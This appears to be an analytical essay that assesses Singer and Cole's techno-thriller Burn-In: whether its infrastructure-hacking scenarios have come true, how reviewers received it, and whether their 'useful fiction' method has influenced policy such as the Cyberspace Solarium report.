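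Unease about AI has spread. Pew found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about it, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 per cent worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently. DG Trésor cites a 2025 survey in which 62 per cent of French people thought AI put jobs at risk.

There are also signs of the novel's unlikely coalition. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Local campaigns against data centres have also united left and right. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. But the campaigners mostly complain about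 electricity bills, water and noise rather than lost jobs.

Violence has been rare. In April 2026 San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Prosecutors said he had a document warning that AI would lead to human extinction. If prosecutors are right about his motive, he feared something close to the robot uprising that Singer thinks distracts people from the industrial revolution under way.

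### Attacks through connected systems

The attacks in the novel depend on the Internet of Things, the everyday devices and city equipment now connected to networks. In a waterworks, for example, a sensor measures the level of a chemical, a controller compares it with the level the operator has set, and a pump adjusts the dose. If the operator can change the setting remotely, an intruder with the same access can make the pump add a dangerous amount. Singer told Vercellone that designers were neglecting security, as happened with the early internet. On the podcast he added that a killer could use a smart home to murder somebody without leaving his own house. The novel's attacker models his disasters on the ten biblical plagues because he knows that apocalyptic images arouse fear, Singer explained to Hayes.

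When the book came out, Singer had a recent example from Israel, where hackers tried to change chlorine levels in the water system in April 2020. The Israelis stopped them, but he doubted that small American utilities were as well defended.

In February 2021 officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had raised the setting for lye in the town's drinking water from 100 parts per million to 11,100 before an operator noticed and reversed it. Singer soon cited this as another scene from the novel that had come true. It is now a poor example, because in 2023 Al Braithwaite, the former city manager, said an employee had probably caused the change by mistake, and the FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion.

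A case from western Norway is better evidence. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger and released about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Norway's security service blamed Russia. Nobody was hurt, and the flow was tiny compared with the flood in the novel, but outsiders had taken control of a dam through a network, as Singer and Cole had imagined.

Schake's remaining objection is to the "Lone Genius", a single villain who writes the code for several interlocking disasters while a distant mastermind directs him. There is a precedent for a single attacker with a grudge. After the council in Maroochy Shire, Australia, turned him down for a job, Vitek Boden used a laptop and a radio in 2000 to make its pumping stations spill about 800,000 litres of raw sewage.

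AI may also be reducing the skill such an attacker needs. The UK AI Security Institute found that recent models can complete an attack on a simulated company network in some runs, though without active defenders. But Boden had worked for the company that installed the sewage controls and knew how they behaved. The novel's attacker would need similar knowledge of dams, sewers, cash machines and air taxis, or a model that could work it out for him.

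## How the book was received and whether it influenced policy

Singer and Cole wrote *Burn-In* for decision-makers as well as thriller readers. They argue that officials are more likely to finish a gripping novel than a white paper, and more likely to recommend it to a colleague. They compare the method to hiding spinach in a child's fruit smoothie. They also think such a story may be valuable for "what it prevents", so a forecast can succeed by helping to stop the events it describes.

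To show that leaders needed help understanding AI, Singer said that 91 per cent of them called it the most important technology but only 14 per cent said they understood it. The 91 per cent probably comes from a 2019 survey by Edelman, a public relations firm. CNAS's *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* (2020) reports that 91 per cent of the 300 technology executives in that survey thought AI would be the next revolution in technology, as did 84 per cent of the public. But technology executives are not typical leaders, and many of them sell AI. The source of the 14 per cent, the figure that would justify writing the book, is unclear.

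The claim that the book could help prevent the attacks it describes is difficult to test, because if hackers did cause a flood in Washington, Singer and Cole would have predicted it, and if none did, that could be credited to their warning. The fairest check is to look for a decision somebody made differently because of the book.

### What reviewers thought

Military and security reviewers liked the novel most. Sullivan called it a primer on future war and crime and recommended it for training officers, senior sergeants and police managers. Bebber thought it essential reading and said that quibbles about the fictional elements missed the point. Steve Leonard, the Modern War Institute reviewer, found it "captivating and oftentimes brilliant". Kirby Dennis, a US Army officer writing in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, also admired it but regretted that it left out what rival states might do with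 AI.

Many of these reviewers belong to the same professional circle as Singer and Cole. In *From the bookshelf* (2020), published in an Australian defence think tank's outlet, The Strategist, the reviewer discloses that he has known and worked with both men for nearly a decade. He still found their way of introducing technologies "slightly clunky", like product placement in a film. Niloofar Razi Howe gave the book the top rating of four trench coats in The Cipher Brief. Her biography there lists a fellowship at New America, where Singer works, but she does not mention the connection in her review.

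The praise may be sincere, but these reviewers already cared about the subject, and most would have read a white paper on it. Singer and Cole need to reach people who wouldn't, and those people will finish the book only if the story is good.

Reviewers were less enthusiastic about the story. Rosenzweig thought the plot was not the reason to read the book, and that judged on plot alone it would be like many other escapist thrillers. Kirkus Reviews found it in some ways typical of the genre, but with clever details and a premise that could support a series. Publishers Weekly called the novel perceptive and very human but warned that the amount of information could "feel like homework".

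Rick Howard wrote the harshest review, for the Cybersecurity Canon, a project that picks out books security professionals should read. He gave the novel two stars and advised against admitting it to the Canon's hall of fame. He thought Singer and Cole explain the technology successfully "but just miss on the story". He also quoted a Goodreads reader who said that it "reads like a power-point review, intended for Marine Corps Captains". That criticism is especially damaging because Cole and Singer present useful fiction as the cure for PowerPoint.

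### Readers, briefings and the Solarium report

There is some evidence that officials read *Burn-In*. Useful Fiction, Singer and Cole's company, quotes the head of Army Cyber Command as having loved the book and read it twice. According to the announcement of their Defense One column, *Burn-In* and their novel *Ghost Fleet* both went onto US military reading lists, but the announcement doesn't name the lists, and one of its two press contacts is at Useful Fiction. The company's summary of its work mentions reading lists for *Ghost Fleet* but not for *Burn-In*.

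The evidence for the briefings is Singer's own account. He told Vercellone that even before publication, he and Cole had presented some of the book's lessons to the Joint Special Operations Command, the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. Vercellone also mentioned the CIA, the White House and Congress in the question, but Singer did not confirm briefing any of them on *Burn-In*. Cole and Singer list the CIA among the places that invited them to talk about *Ghost Fleet*, which may explain the confusion.

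The best-documented use of the novel's world is in the March 2020 report of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to devise a strategy against serious cyberattacks. The commissioners feared that their report would go unread, like the warnings about terrorism before September 2001, so they opened it with a short story. *A Warning from Tomorrow* (Singer and Cole, 2020) puts the reader in the place of a Senate aide looking across the Potomac from an emergency office. The river is red because hackers made the treatment plants release the wrong chemicals. Floodwater has left an oily sludge around the Mall, black smudges mark where hijacked drones and air taxis crashed, and refugees from a toxic rail accident in Baltimore are camping in the parks.

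The aide is drafting a cybersecurity bill, mostly by copying the language of a law passed after the September 2001 attacks. The servers are down, so an intern had to fetch a paper copy from the Library of Congress. The aide writes that the government "must…" and can't think how to finish the sentence, because any law will now be too late. The ending is clever for this audience, since the next 120 or so pages offer ways to finish the sentence.

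The story fits the commission's mood better than its strategy. The report proposes "layered cyber deterrence", which includes retaliating against attackers and is aimed mainly at states such as China and Russia. The aide never says who attacked Washington, but in the novel the attacker is a bereaved man who wants to bring the whole system down, and the threat of American retaliation would hardly stop him. The disasters are a stronger argument for the report's other proposals, such as securing critical networks and planning how to restart the economy after an attack.

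The defence act that became law in January 2021 contained about two dozen of the commission's recommendations, including a National Cyber Director in the White House. But the commission's chairmen, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, were sitting members of Congress who had attached draft bills to the report, and news of a huge Russian intrusion through SolarWinds software broke the month before. Those facts are enough to explain why the law passed, without crediting Singer and Cole's story. The story may have won the report some readers, but not all of them liked it. Internet Governance Project's *The Report of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) mocked the "snazzy start", with Singer and Cole "pretending to be science fiction writers", and complained that much of Washington's cyber community seemed to think a new Cold War was coming.

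### What *Ghost Fleet* changed

*Ghost Fleet* has had five more years than *Burn-In* to influence policy, and Cole and Singer claim much more influence for it. They say they have briefed its lessons at over 75 military and government organisations. The National Interest's *Want to Be a Good Strategist?* confirms that the Navy and the Marine Corps both put the novel on their reading lists. Jacobsen, in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, adds that many commanders asked their subordinates to read it.

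Cole and Singer's best example of their fiction changing a decision concerns their earlier novel, *Ghost Fleet*. In their account, an admiral yawned in the "Tank", the secure room where the Joint Chiefs of Staff meet, and explained that the book had kept him up. One of its nightmare scenarios involved his own programme, and an endnote showed that it was not made up. The admiral beside him promised to look at the book, which eventually led to an investigation to fix the weakness. Cole and Singer name neither the admirals nor the weakness, perhaps because of secrecy, so outsiders cannot check the story. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* likewise reports three government investigations only as something the two "have claimed".

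Cole and Singer say that the Navy named a $3.6 billion programme for unmanned ships "Ghost Fleet", although Singer told Vercellone it was $3 billion. A programme called Ghost Fleet Overlord did convert commercial vessels to sail themselves. According to Baird Maritime's *US Navy assumes responsibility for Overlord unmanned vessel program*, the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office started it in 2018 and later handed it to the Navy. The U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021) describes how one of the ships, *Nomad*, travelled 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to the West Coast through the Panama Canal.

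The Pentagon may well have taken the name for its robot fleet from the novel *Ghost Fleet*, but "ghost fleet" was already sailors' slang for mothballed warships and is an obvious name for ships without crews. The Pentagon did not get the idea of a robot fleet from the novel, where the term refers to old warships that sailors crew again.

The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into the military's computers, has a much better claim to have changed American cyber policy than either of Singer and Cole's novels. Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016) describes how Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983 and asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs whether it could really happen. A week later the general told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan signed a directive on computer security in 1984. So far, no comparable evidence of influence has emerged for either novel.

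### Experiments on fiction and political views

Singer has complained that the robot-uprising plot has distorted debates about autonomous weapons, but a 2018 study by Young and Carpenter gives little support to the idea that it has misled the public. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and reported on Good Authority, a political science site, that calling the weapons "killer robots" did not make people more opposed to them. Asking about science-fiction films first increased opposition only among people who had seen a great many, and they were more hostile to the weapons anyway. The survey could not show that the films had caused this hostility, because the researchers did not choose who watched what. It also did not cover the people Singer was talking about, who were officials at the Pentagon and the United Nations.

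In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) ran three experiments with 272 adults and about 700 students. They randomly assigned some participants to read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watch clips from the film, while others saw nothing. The first experiment also tested *Divergent*. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how justified various actions would be against a government that people perceived as unjust. In the pooled results, *The Hunger Games* raised the average rating for armed rebellion from 20 to 27, for violent protest from 21 to 27, and for cyberattacks from 30 to 34. Ratings for civil disobedience hardly changed, and trust in politicians did not fall.

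Violence alone did not explain the effect, since clips from the *Fast and Furious* films produced no significant change. Jones and Paris emphasise on Good Authority that real news about protests in Thailand also had little effect. However, in that third experiment the *Hunger Games* group rated cyberattacks the same as people who had seen nothing, and the differences on rebellion and violent protest were small enough to be chance. The experiments measured opinions straight after the story, so they don't show whether a shift of a few points lasts.

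These results are encouraging for Singer and Cole because a short piece of fiction changed political opinions, but slightly alarming because it made them more favourable to the kind of attack that *Burn-In* warns against. *Burn-In* might well have a different effect, since the heroine of *The Hunger Games* is a rebel and Keegan works for the FBI. Still, the attacker in the novel has lost his wife and child, and Singer and Cole can't control whether readers side with him.

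In 2020 Freling and colleagues pooled 61 studies that compared anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes persuaded people more when the subject was emotionally engaging, such as a severe threat or a danger to their own health, and statistics persuaded them more when it was not. A flood in the reader's own city is clearly emotionally engaging, so the finding supports Singer and Cole on the comparison with white papers, though it does not show that readers made better decisions.

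### Criticism of the method

Emotion can distort a reader's judgement of risk, and so can detail. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group's estimate was about three times higher, even though a break that follows an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. A thriller is full of details like the invasion, and endnotes make them more convincing.

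Officials who use novels like *Burn-In* to plan may prepare for the wrong threats, because few novelists would write about an attack on billing systems. In February 2024, criminals locked up the billing systems of Change Healthcare, an American payments company, and disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country for weeks.

Jacobsen, a US Air Force colonel, values this kind of fiction and credits *Ghost Fleet* with alerting readers to the possibility of war with China. But he points out that a story "smuggles in assumptions", and that a writer who gets the future badly wrong can say it was only fiction. In *Ghost Fleet*, a vague "Directorate" has replaced the Chinese Communist Party, so Singer and Cole don't have to deal with the party's actual aims. The danger of nuclear war is nearly absent, and a single high-tech gun settles the final battle. A reader could learn a lot about new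 weapons and still have a poor idea of how such a war would start or end.

Singer and Cole (2025) answered part of this in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*. They said an unnamed American military professor had misread them as techno-optimists, when they had meant to show that misplaced faith in technology leads to disaster. Their reply is fair about technology, since American systems fail badly at the start of *Ghost Fleet*, but it doesn't address the missing nuclear weapons.

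Singer and Cole say their stories are not predictions, but they don't apply this defence very consistently. When an interviewer asked which predictions in their earlier novel, Ghost Fleet, had come true and which had not, they listed successes, which they call "Ghost Fleet moments", and then mentioned information warfare as something they had lacked room for. They counted the Navy's decision to retire its railgun as a success, even though the railgun wins the war in the novel, so it is hard to see what they would count as a miss.

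### Television and later stories

CBS put a drama based on *Burn-In* into development on 15 December 2020, according to the Atlantic Council's *CBS produces drama ‘Burn In’ based on Cole’s novel* (2020). Andreeva and Petski, in *‘Burn In’ AI Drama Based On Book In Works At CBS*, reported that Rob Doherty, creator of the detective series *Elementary*, would write it and that Singer and Cole would be among the executive producers. Like most projects at that stage, it has not become a series.

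Singer and Cole have had much more success with commissioned work. They started Useful Fiction in 2021 and say they have since worked with over 60 partners, including every US military service. The titles listed in Singer's *Useful Fiction* include stories for American intelligence agencies in 2022, the House Armed Services Committee in 2023 and Special Operations Command in June 2026. In 2025, Singer and Cole said clients had used such stories to make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments" that would not otherwise have been approved, but they did not identify the investments.

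If that is right, useful fiction does change decisions, but as advocacy for whoever commissions it. A client that wants money for a programme has little reason to pay for a story in which the programme fails. The same problem affects *Task Force Talon*, a novel that Singer and Cole finished for the US Army in 2025, which teaches Army doctrine through the adventures of a young officer. They know that good stories need friction and a clever enemy, but few generals would risk commissioning a book in which the doctrine is wrong.

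The stories in Defense One are under less of this pressure because no armed service commissions them. The first, in February 2026, was about special forces, space and China's growing presence in Latin America, and "The Quantum Curtain" followed in March. Their readers, however, already follow defence policy and were willing to read white papers anyway.
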